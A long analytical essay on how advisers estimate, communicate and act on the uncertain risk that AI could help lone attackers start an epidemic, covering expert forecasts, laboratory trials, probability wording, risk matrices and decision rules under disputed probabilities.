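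Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median for the annual risk was 0.1% (0.01% to 1%), rising to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) if AI crosses the two thresholds. These figures support the model less strongly than they seem to, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning in it. They also disagreed a great deal, with ranges spanning about a factor of ten for the number of people, 100 for the risk of an epidemic, and 1,000 for expected deaths.

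The method is weakest when the estimates are all wrong in the same direction. If an analyst doubles the true value of each of six factors, the product is 64 times too high. The model also covers only the route its author thought of, and it treats attackers' choices as fixed percentages, although real attackers respond to defences. It is most useful for finding out which assumption two people disagree about.

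### Asking specialists and forecasters

Williams and colleagues surveyed 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters. The 0.3% forecast of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 is the specialists' median answer. Respondents also estimated how their forecasts would change if LLMs could do each of 13 things by early 2026. The specialists' median rose to 1.5% if an LLM could match the best of several teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

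SecureBio and the Forecasting Research Institute then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had reached this level by April 2025. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the median respondent had not expected this until after 2030.

People who did not expect a result until the 2030s, but are asked to imagine it in early 2026, will probably also imagine that AI is advancing faster in every other way. Their 1.5% may therefore describe a world of rapid progress rather than the effect of one test score, and it would be wrong to conclude that the risk had risen to 1.5% overnight. When the Institute surveyed a different group later in 2025, the median was again 0.3%, for an event with a slightly wider definition. This group may not have known about o3's result, or may have thought it less important than the first group had.

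The specialists thought two kinds of protection would together remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Their median forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a flu virus, but 0.4% if both protections were also in place. First, companies would keep their most advanced models closed, so that nobody could download them, and make the models' safeguards hard to bypass. Second, major economies would require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. These forecasts are opinions about measures at full strength, and no one has tested whether companies and governments could achieve that.

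A median also doesn't show how far apart the answers are. In the later survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk below 0.005% (1 in 20,000) and a quarter put it above 1%. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast of human extinction from disease by 2100 was 1.01% among specialists in biological risk and 0.012% among superforecasters, more than an 80-fold difference, though the comparison included only seven specialists. Williams notes that the two groups gave fairly similar answers about particular causes, such as laboratory leaks and bioweapons. One possible explanation is that some forecasters did not connect their overall estimate with their estimates of the causes.

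### A forecast that somebody could check

Forecasters rarely learn how accurate their judgements of biological risk are. The Active Site trial, which compared novices with and without LLMs in a laboratory, gave them a chance to find out. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the share of novices who would complete the three core tasks.

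| | Internet only | With LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters came closest, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. Perhaps people who have practised a skill for years forget how hard it was to learn. But the groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the answers, the groups came out in the same order more than 75% of the time, so the order is probably real but far from certain.

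Other evidence also doesn't suggest that governments should always prefer superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters and specialists on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and finds that the two groups did about equally well overall.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which seems a small change for people who had just learned that their median forecast for the LLM group was five times too high.

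It may still have been reasonable. The trial tested novices, but the question also covered laboratory accidents, states and trained scientists. In Righetti's model, too, most of the risk before AI comes from people with PhDs, whom the trial did not test. Forecasters did expect better results from novices to matter. When asked to suppose that a repeat of the trial found a 25% success rate with LLMs and 5% without, they gave a median forecast of 0.7% for an outbreak.

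The forecasters' answers were also much closer together in the second survey. Parry and colleagues see this as growing consensus, but the participants had seen each other's forecasts as well as the result, so some may simply have moved their answers closer to everyone else's.

Specialists have both underestimated and overestimated what AI can do in biology. In one survey, they expected AI to take years longer than it did to match top virologists on a written test. In another, they expected it to help novices in the laboratory far more than it did. Someone who had seen only one of these mistakes might conclude that experts always err in that direction.

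### How the question changes the number

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number one hears. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, even though everyone could see that the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

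A published estimate is more credible than a random number from a wheel, so it may be a harder anchor to ignore. Two of the Institute's surveys have now produced the figure 0.3%. The two groups may have reached it independently, or some people in the second may have read about the first. An adviser can avoid this problem by collecting written estimates before anyone sees a number. The reviewers of the GovAI model did not give estimates this way, so the survey by Williams and colleagues is a more independent check on Righetti's figures, which its participants had not seen.

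People also give ranges that are too narrow. Alpert and Raiffa (1982) asked people to answer factual questions with ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answer. About 43% of the right answers fell outside the ranges, when only 2% should have. The engineers who misjudged the embankment made the same error. It also occurred among the GovAI reviewers. Some of them gave 90% ranges for the same quantity that did not overlap, so at least one of the ranges must miss the true value. An official who receives a range of 0.1% to 1% from a single expert should therefore assume that a range reflecting the expert's actual uncertainty would be wider.

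The format of the answer can matter more than either of these biases. In its 2022 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. It then showed members of the same sample examples of unlikely events and had them answer in odds, such as "1 in X". According to a discussion below *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, these estimates were about a million times lower, a drop that would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

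It is hard to say which answer people believed. Asking for a percentage suggests a number between 1 and 99, so someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 1% or 2% without meaning a risk that large. But the examples in the other version may also have anchored people by suggesting that a normal answer has many zeros. The format and the examples changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Superforecasters are used to thinking about probabilities, so their answers would probably shift less than the public's did, but that needs testing.

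Low probabilities are hard to elicit accurately even when the answer format is fixed. The Institute's post *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* points out that people who would otherwise ignore a tiny chance give it too much weight once asked about it. A survey on catastrophe may therefore create some of the concern it reports.

An adviser could ask each expert for the probability twice, some days apart, once as a percentage and once as odds, with a short scale of familiar risks for comparison each time. An expert who answers 1% on Monday and 1 in 100,000 on Thursday has no settled view of the probability. The adviser should report that instead of averaging the two answers, because the average would be meaningless.

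### When the worst cases dominate the loss

Deaths from epidemics are heavy-tailed, which means that the largest epidemics are rare but kill so many people that they dominate the average. One pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, which caused about 20 million excess deaths, can kill more people than hundreds of smaller epidemics combined. Human height is not heavy-tailed, so if the tallest person in the world walked into a full stadium, the average height of the people inside would hardly change.

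Righetti compared several ways of estimating the average deaths from an epidemic. Most gave between 1 million and 4.5 million. When he left out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fell to between 400,000 and 1.1 million. The average therefore depends heavily on events that hardly anyone alive has experienced. Forecasters, and specialists in particular, thought a human-caused epidemic of that size was far less likely than the history of natural ones suggests. If they are right, the historical average is too high an estimate of the deaths from a human-caused epidemic.

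Heavy-tailed losses often roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event kills more than *x* people is (*m*/*x*)^α. Here *m* is the death toll of the smallest event counted, and a lower α means a heavier tail. In chemical and biological terrorism, an attack ten times as large is about a third as likely, so α is about 0.48. When α is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite unless the analyst sets a limit on the size of an attack, and the result then depends heavily on that limit. Raising it from 10 million deaths to 100 million makes the average more than three times as large.

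Heavy tails also affect how an official should read the GovAI figures. The estimate of 2,000 deaths a year is the median of many simulated results, 90% of which fall between 146 and 35,000. Expected loss is a mean, and the very large results pull the mean above the median. If the results are roughly lognormal (symmetric around the median on a logarithmic scale), as that range suggests, the mean is roughly 9,000. Someone comparing this risk with road deaths should use the mean, since road deaths vary so little from year to year that their mean and median are almost the same.

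A change that barely affects the probability can also greatly increase the loss. In a further scenario, Righetti supposes that AI also helps identify more dangerous viruses. The annual risk rises only from about 1.0% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year.

### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

Sometimes a report puts a risk at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should take such a figure at face value, because it is the probability of disaster only if the report's argument is sound. They write the full probability as

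P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. The report supplies only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if the argument holds.

Suppose that figure is 1 in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the disaster would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument were flawed. The second half of the formula then comes to 1 in a million. The probability of disaster is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

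A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers that estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate is probably higher. Mistakes can be in the theory, the model that applies it, or the arithmetic. In 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

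They also found an example in the safety case for a particle collider. The argument relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind. But people can exist only on a planet that has survived, so they would observe their own planet's survival even if such disasters were common. The collider ran for five years before two researchers noticed this flaw. Their corrected calculation still put the risk below one in a trillion a year, but the original report's argument had not justified its confidence.

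Some experts have claimed much smaller probabilities. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a calculation error must be far greater than that.

The argument also applies to reassurances about AI. Suppose a company calculates that its new model adds less than 1 in 10 million to the annual risk of a catastrophe. The chance that its testers missed a serious capability probably matters far more than that figure, so better tests would help more than a more detailed calculation.

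The argument is weaker for larger estimates, because they could be too high as well as too low. Doubt about Righetti's 0.15% is a reason to widen the range, but it doesn't by itself show that the risk is higher than he thinks.

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. There is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two chances cancel out. They don't cancel out for biological weapons, which do have a plausible route to disaster. A better criticism of the formula is that its result depends on P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues admit that in the collider case people have very little idea what it is. Anyone can get an alarming total by choosing a high value, so the formula is a poor way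 to replace a tiny estimate, even though it gives good reason to distrust one.

They advise having other people repeat the calculation, looking for separate arguments that would not fail for the same reason, and assigning one team to defend the estimate and another to attack it.

### The case against using these numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely at all on estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. Much of their argument also applies to engineered epidemics. A probability can come from past cases, a tested theory, or someone's judgement. AI extinction has no similar past cases, and no theory like the physics astronomers use to estimate the chance of asteroid impacts. The estimates therefore rest on judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call them "feelings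 dressed up as numbers".

A forecaster's record on other questions doesn't solve the problem, they argue, because scoring cannot detect exaggeration of very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. To be 95% sure that the first would score better, a judge would need on the order of 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. A person could therefore report every one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred and still have an excellent record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also leaves open whether people who forecast well over a few years hold different views about long-term risks.

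Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a reason, and that a median expert estimate of 1% is a weak one. They prefer policies that do some good whether the risk turns out to be large or negligible.

Their criticism is only partly true of biology. Natural epidemics, past terrorist plots and laboratory trials provide evidence about some of the factors, whereas there is no comparable evidence for extinction by AI. But there is hardly any evidence about how many capable people would try, and Righetti's result depends heavily on that number. The forecasts also range from 0.005% to 1%, so they seem to show how much forecasters disagree more than how large the risk is.

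One reply is that officials can't avoid the judgement by refusing to write it down. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point about the Challenger disaster, where the engineers also had no large trials to rely on. If doing nothing is an option, somebody has to compare it with the others using whatever rough estimates are available. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves judge the probability of an unprecedented event when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. Their claim is harder to check because it uses words instead of a number.

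Some of the forecasts can be tested. The Active Site trial showed within months that most forecasters had expected too much of LLMs. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such forecasts of what AI will be able to do by a certain date, because a good record on some of them is evidence about the next. A government could therefore put more effort into forecasting the parts of the problem that somebody will soon measure, such as the result of the next laboratory trial.

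They also ask forecasters to explain how they reached their numbers and say that policymakers should ignore surveys that present only an aggregate. By that standard, Righetti's model is more useful to a government than a bare median of 0.3%, though neither may be accurate. An adviser who thinks Righetti has overestimated how many graduates would attempt an attack can change that figure in the online version of the model and see how the risk changes.

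## Reporting the estimate to those who decide

An adviser can describe one estimate in several ways, and a minister may react differently to each. Righetti puts the chance of an epidemic started by lone attackers at 0.15% a year, before counting the AI help he considers. The adviser could also call this about 1 in 670 a year, 4.4% over 30 years if nothing changes, or "very unlikely". If she wants the minister to worry, she can say that AI might make such an epidemic seven times as likely. All of these are defensible, so she can't choose between them on accuracy alone.

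### Words and numbers

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies told policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

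Kent proposed fixed meanings for a few phrases, from "almost certain" (about 93%) down to "almost certainly not" (about 7%). He wanted analysts to reserve "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and never to strengthen it with a word like "serious". Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought the scheme gave language a false precision. They also pointed out, and Kent admitted, that many readers would ignore the definitions. Wark surveyed how people in this field used such phrases in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, and found general agreement about "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about the others.

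*ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, now requires American analysts to choose from two lists of seven terms for probability. The lowest terms, "almost no chance" and "remote", cover 1% to 5%, according to *ICD 203 Seven-Point Probability Scale* (2026). British intelligence uses a similar scale, on which "remote chance" means anything up to about 5%.

These scales are too coarse for rare catastrophes. If AI raised the risk in Righetti's estimate from 0.15% to 1.0%, a British analyst would write "remote chance" both before and after. On the American scale, 0.15% falls below the lowest band.

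The best experiments on such scales come from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, also gives its probability terms fixed meanings. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probabilities its authors intended. Some volunteers saw a numerical range beside each term. The rest saw only the words, though about half of that group could look up the definitions in a separate table.

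| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median reading, no range in the sentence | Median reading, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without a range in the sentence, the median reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The separate table helped a little. Printing the range beside the term helped more, and cut the share of estimates outside the IPCC's range from 53% to 41%. But even with the range in front of them, at least half the readers put "very unlikely" at 17% or more. (The researchers had turned one of the three "very unlikely" sentences into a double negative, which may have confused people.)

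In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages. Verma, Howgego and Padma report that about 27% of people understood the IPCC's meaning from the words alone, and 40% did when the numbers were included. Budescu told them that readers' own opinions of an event may have affected their answers.

In these studies, people took terms for low probabilities to mean higher probabilities than intended. An adviser who calls a biological catastrophe "very unlikely" may therefore alarm a minister more than she means to, although the experiments did not test any term for a probability below 1%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) recommends always printing a numerical range beside the term and changing the official definitions to match ordinary usage. Changing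 the definitions would not help with rare catastrophes, because the ordinary meaning of "very unlikely" is even further from 0.15% than the official one.

Some practitioners dislike this approach. A writer in The Cipher Brief, a US national security publication, calls the American scale restrictive and cumbersome, and argues that the best intelligence work is often a quick call or email. Yet when he says analysts are "quite unlikely" to use the scale, he adds in brackets that he means less than 30% of the time, apparently because he felt the words needed a number. The US Defense Intelligence Agency tried printing percentages in two of its main product lines as early as 1976, according to a CIA article.

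An estimate of the risk of a rare catastrophe should give the number first and any verbal label after it. It also helps to give every figure out of the same total. Most people can see at once that 100 in 10,000 is more than 15 in 10,000. The same risks are easier to confuse when written as 1 in 100 and about 1 in 670, because the larger denominator means a smaller risk.

### How long a period to use

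A minister who ignores an annual risk may not ignore the same risk stated over 30 years. The specialists' median forecast of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 was 0.3%, or 1.5% if LLMs match top virologists. If the risk were the same every year and the years were independent, the chance of at least one such epidemic over 30 years would be 8.6% (1 − 0.997³⁰) in the first case and 36.5% in the second.

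*Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, tested whether people respond differently to the risk of driving when it is stated per trip or over a lifetime. The participants were 79 people, mostly students. The paper estimated that about 1 in 3.5 million car trips ended in a fatal accident, or about 1% over the 40,000 trips in fifty years of driving. Only 10% of people who saw the single-trip figures expected to change how often they wore a seat belt, compared with 39% of those who saw the lifetime figures. But the first group also read that seat belts were "just not necessary" and the second that they were "quite important", so the difference may be due to the advice.

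Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes better experiments by Shereen Chaudhry, Michael Hand and Howard Kunreuther. In one, about 2,000 people played a game, deciding each year whether to insure a house against flooding. Those shown the risk as 26% over 30 years were 15 percentage points more likely to buy insurance at the start than those shown it as 1% a year. The effect did not fade over 15 rounds, even after a flood.

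It is less clear that they made better decisions. The insurance cost exactly the expected loss, so on average people did equally well with or without it. In another version, some people faced a price nearly three times the expected loss. They bought less insurance overall, but the researchers found no sign that the 30-year figure had less influence on them. Stating the risk over a longer period seems to make people buy more protection whether or not it is good value.

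The researchers suggest that a 0.1% annual risk might need to be stated over an even longer period, for example as an 18% chance over 200 years. A period that long may be reasonable for floods, but nobody knows what AI or medicine will be like in 20 years, let alone 200. Even the 30-year figures above depend on a constant annual risk, which is hard to believe while AI is changing so fast. If the risk is 0.3% a year for five years and then rises to 1.5%, the 30-year total is about 32%. If better defences instead halve it to 0.15% after the first five years, the total is about 5%.

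The years may not be independent either. If experts disagree about whether such attacks are feasible at all, and the annual risk is equally likely to be 3% or zero, the risk in the first year is 1.5%. Over 30 years the risk is about 30%, rather than the 36.5% it would be if each year carried an independent 1.5% risk, because each year without an attack makes it more likely that the annual risk is zero.

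The adviser should choose a period that matches the decision. For a company releasing a model, that might be the time until a better one replaces it, and for a law it might be ten years. She should also give the annual figure and say what she has assumed about later years. She has to add up costs over the same period as the risk. Over 30 years, a safeguard that costs £100 million a year costs £3 billion.

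### Ranges and disagreement

Readers notice how wide a range is. In the 2009 climate experiment, some volunteers saw narrower ranges than the IPCC's own, and they interpreted the terms more narrowly. For "very likely", the gap between the lowest and highest values they thought the authors could mean fell from 23 percentage points to 11. An adviser who prints a narrow range will therefore convey precision she may not have.

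Probability and confidence are also easy to confuse. "Low confidence" in an estimate of 0.3% means the true figure could be much lower or much higher, but a hurried minister may take it to mean the threat is doubtful. American analysts have to explain the basis for their confidence, partly because of past failures. The National Intelligence University notes that the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was one that used such language without explaining it. ODNI also asks analysts to state the causes of uncertainty, the assumptions behind a judgement and, where appropriate, what new evidence would change it, all of which are more useful to a minister than the label.

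A median doesn't show how much experts disagree, so a briefing should also include the spread of their answers and an explanation of what they disagree about. If they disagree about how many capable people would ever try to cause an epidemic, as is largely the case with Righetti's model, the minister can ask the police and the intelligence services about this.

### Comparisons and risk matrices

Comparing an unfamiliar risk with a familiar one can help, but only if the two figures describe similar events. For example, the specialists' 0.3% for a human-caused epidemic is close to the historical rate that forecasters found for natural diseases that kill more than 1% of the world's population. An adviser who called the two equally likely would be comparing events of very different sizes, because the threshold for the human-caused epidemic was 100,000 deaths, while 1% of the world's population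 is about 80 million people.

Converting deaths into money makes more comparisons possible, but it requires putting a value on each death. Righetti equates the 12,000 expected deaths a year that AI might add with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million per death, and compares that total with OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. A minister might prefer a different value per death, so the briefing should state the one used.

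Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity in which each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. National risk registers often present risks this way. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined the mathematics of these grids. His most worrying result, which Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) explain in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, is that a matrix can do worse than ranking risks at random.

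A two-by-two matrix might count an annual chance above 50% as high, and a toll above 50 deaths as high. It would rate a threat "high" if both are high, "medium" if only one is, and "low" if neither is. Suppose deadlier threats are less likely, with the percentage chance and the number of deaths always adding up to 75.

| Threat | Annual chance | Deaths | Rating | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
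| A | 40% | 35 | Low | 14 |
| B | 10% | 65 | Medium | 6.5 |
| C | 70% | 5 | Medium | 3.5 |

The matrix ranks the worst threat last, and it would do the same with any threats that fit the pattern. A "medium" threat has one figure above 50, so the other is below 25 and the expected deaths are below 12.5. A "low" threat has both figures between 25 and 50, so its expected deaths are at least 12.5.

Vatanpour and colleagues checked whether this matters in practice, using 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions. The more severe infections were rarer. The matrix still put the real infections in roughly the right order, although the risks of those in its "low" category differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers found the reversal only when they added invented cases based on the same trend. They concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not drive them.

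That lack of resolution is probably the bigger problem for rare catastrophes, which all fall in the same corner of the matrix. Suppose the lowest likelihood band is "under 1%" and the highest severity band is "over 1,000 deaths". A 1 in 100,000 chance of 2,000 deaths would share a cell with a 1 in 200 chance of 20 million deaths, although the expected deaths are 0.02 and 100,000. If a minister's office insists on a matrix, the adviser can write the probability and the range of deaths inside the cell.

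### Details that a briefing should leave out

True information that can cause harm if it spreads is called an information hazard. Briefings get copied, forwarded and sometimes leaked, so one that explains how an attack might work could help someone carry it out. The writer may overlook this risk if each fact is already public, but gathering and ordering the facts can itself help an attacker.

For each technical detail, the adviser can ask whether leaving it out might change the minister's decision. The decision to require screening of DNA orders depends on how much screening would reduce the risk, and naming a pathogen or giving the steps for making it would add almost nothing. Some decisions need more detail: a health department cannot buy a vaccine without knowing the disease, so the officials who place the order need to know which disease it is, though the rest of the cabinet does not.

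A classified briefing lets ministers see sensitive evidence, but it also reduces the number of people who can find mistakes in it. Ministers cannot ask an outside biologist for a second opinion, and they may take the secrecy as a sign that the evidence is good. In 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee found that the public version of the Iraq estimate had left out caveats that were in the secret one. Outsiders saw firmer claims than the analysts had made, and could not check them.

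Companies and scientists who have to obey a costly rule can reasonably distrust evidence they are not allowed to see, particularly if it comes from an agency that would gain money or power from the rule. One partial remedy is to have specialists with security clearance and no stake in the outcome review the evidence, and to publish their names and conclusions. Another is to give two estimates, one based on the public evidence alone and one that includes the secret evidence. If the first is 0.1% a year and the second is 0.3%, the minister can see how much depends on sources that few people have checked.

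### Advocates and advisers

Hayley Severance, who works on biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, writes that policymakers must understand biological risks and "be motivated to act". She recommends simple messages, stories and fictional scenarios with simulated newscasts. She also wants industry, academia and security specialists to agree on a vision of the risk, because policymakers are more confident when they hear the same message from different people. She rejects scare tactics and warns that overregulation could lose the benefits of biotechnology.

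This is a sensible approach for an organisation that wants governments to act on a neglected problem. An adviser's job is different, because a minister who understands the briefing should still feel free to do nothing. A simulated newscast shows a catastrophe as though it had happened, and it is equally gripping whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The same was true of the test tubes Casagrande took to the White House. A shared message can also hide disagreement, and a minister should not count it as several independent opinions.

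No format is completely neutral, since even the choice to state a risk over one year or over ten affects what people do. But an adviser can ask a colleague who disagrees with her whether the draft is fair.

### A specimen briefing

This example is for a minister in late 2026 and uses only published estimates.

> This briefing covers the chance that, in any one year, up to five people acting alone will start an epidemic that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, puts it at 15 in 10,000 (90% range: 2 to 140) before AI adds substantial help, and at about 100 in 10,000 (15 to 1,300) if AI enables a further tenth of science and engineering graduates to make a flu virus, also helps with planning, and nobody adds safeguards. Eleven reviewers who had read his draft gave medians of 10 and 60 in 10,000. Over five years, his estimates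 become about 75 and 490 in 10,000 if the annual risk stays constant, which it may not. These figures exclude states, larger groups, accidents and diseases that do not spread between people. If such an epidemic took off, he would expect 100,000 to 10 million deaths. No published trial shows that AI has reached the level assumed in the higher estimate. The largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices, but it used models from mid-2025, and nobody has published a comparable trial of the newer, better models. Confidence is low because the evidence on how many capable people would try is weak and experts disagree about it. This briefing uses no classified evidence, and the police and intelligence services may know more. A laboratory trial of current models, or better evidence about attackers' intentions, could change the estimate substantially in either direction.

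## Choosing a response when the probability is disputed

The specimen briefing gives a minister two estimates that differ by a factor of about seven, along with reasons to doubt both. Research might narrow the range, but she may have to decide before it is done. She can start by working out what a safeguard would be worth under different estimates. If it is worth its cost under all of them, the dispute doesn't affect her decision. If not, she needs a rule for deciding.

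### What a safeguard is worth

Righetti estimates that AI could add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion. A safeguard that removed a quarter of the added risk would prevent 3,000 expected deaths a year and be worth up to about $25 billion annually. That amount has to cover every cost of the safeguard, including the value of useful research it delays or prevents.

The estimate could easily be different. The medians from Righetti's reviewers imply about 6,000 added deaths, which would halve the safeguard's value to $12.5 billion. An online summary of the study by Righetti gives about 10,000 deaths and $120 billion, or $12 million per death instead of about $8 million. The risk could be several times higher, because the 12,000 figure is the difference between two medians, and the averages are larger. The estimate could also be 100 times too high, perhaps because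 hardly anyone capable of starting an epidemic wants to. The safeguard would then prevent 30 expected deaths a year and be worth $250 million.

Suppose the safeguard costs $100 million a year to run and affects biological research worth $200 billion a year to society. Both figures are invented. The table shows the safeguard's yearly benefit minus its cost, in billions of dollars, depending on how much it slows the research.

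| Research slowed by | Total cost | Righetti's estimate is right | It is twice too high | It is 100 times too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 | +24.9 | +12.4 | +0.15 |
| 1% | 2.1 | +22.9 | +10.4 | −1.85 |
| 7% | 14.1 | +10.9 | −1.6 | −13.85 |

Halving Righetti's estimate changes the choice only if the safeguard slows research by 7%. If it slows research by 1%, the minister does not need to know whether Righetti or his reviewers are closer to the truth, because the safeguard is worth having unless his estimate is about 12 times too high. If it does not slow research at all, it is worth having even if his estimate is 100 times too high.

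She may therefore learn more by studying the safeguard's effect on research than by commissioning another estimate of the risk. Officials can count delayed projects and rejected applications within a year, but nobody knows how to count the people who would attempt an attack.

### Rules for deciding

A minister who minimises expected loss weights each estimate by how likely she thinks it is to be right, then adds up the results. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that Righetti's estimate is right and a 90% chance that it is 100 times too high. The safeguard is then worth about $2.7 billion a year (0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 0.25), so she should adopt it if it slows research by 1%. The best argument for this rule is that it uses all the evidence, including her doubts, and lets her compare this safeguard with other ways to save lives. The main objection is that she may have no good basis for the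 weights, since few people could explain why they chose 10% and not 5%. If she gave Righetti's estimate a 5% chance instead, the safeguard would be worth about $1.5 billion a year and she should reject it.

The precautionary principle is meant for this situation, but people use the name for very different rules. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* (Koplin, Gyngell and Savulescu, 2019) distinguishes negative versions from positive ones. Negative versions only reject uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. The Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, said that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage. Some critics call this empty because no sensible person demands certainty before acting. Koplin and colleagues reply that governments used scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay action on lead, asbestos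 and cigarette smoke.

Positive versions of the precautionary principle require people to act. The strongest would require a government to eliminate every possible threat at any cost. Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such a rule forbids everything, including the precautions. For example, a safeguard that slows the search for new medicines could itself threaten lives, so the rule would forbid both adopting the safeguard and leaving it out.

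Sunstein proposed a narrower principle for catastrophes, under which regulators should consider them even when they are unlikely and be willing to pay for a margin of safety, much as people buy insurance. When nobody can assign probabilities, it may be sensible to guard against the worst case, provided the cost is not too high and the precaution does not create a catastrophe of its own. The best argument for this is that a society can recover from wasted money, but some losses may be permanent.

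A minister could apply Sunstein's idea by acting as if the highest credible estimate were true. If that estimate is Righetti's, the minister would adopt the safeguard even if it slowed research by 7%. But the minister also has to decide which estimates are credible. The top of Righetti's range is 305,000 deaths a year. If AI caused nearly all of those, preventing a quarter of them would be worth over $600 billion, enough to justify stopping all the research in the example. The main objection to the rule is that people who propose the most frightening estimates can control the result.

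She also can't just choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The safeguard removes only a quarter of the added risk, so the worst outcome with it is an epidemic plus the cost of the safeguard, which is slightly worse than an epidemic alone. Following this rule literally would mean rejecting every imperfect safeguard.

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage suggested in 1951, means choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best choice in hindsight. If the safeguard slows research by 1%, the maximum regret is $22.9 billion for rejecting it (if Righetti is right) and $1.85 billion for adopting it (if his estimate is 100 times too high), so the minister should adopt it. If it slows research by 7%, the maximum regret is $10.9 billion for rejecting it and $13.85 billion for adopting it, so she should reject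 it.

The rule is attractive mainly because it needs no probabilities. It also suits officials who will have to explain themselves to an inquiry. But when there are two options and two scenarios, and each option is better in one of them, following the rule always leads the minister to the same choice as giving each scenario a 50% probability.

Adding an option can also change which of the existing options the rule selects, even if the new one is not selected. Suppose someone proposes a stricter safeguard that removes half of the added risk and costs $30 billion a year. If Righetti is right, this safeguard would be the best option, with a net benefit of $20 billion, so the maximum regret of doing nothing rises to $20 billion. The maximum regret is $13.85 billion for the original safeguard, with a 7% slowdown, and $29.5 billion for the stricter one. The rule now selects the original safeguard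 instead of doing nothing, although the evidence about the risk has not changed.

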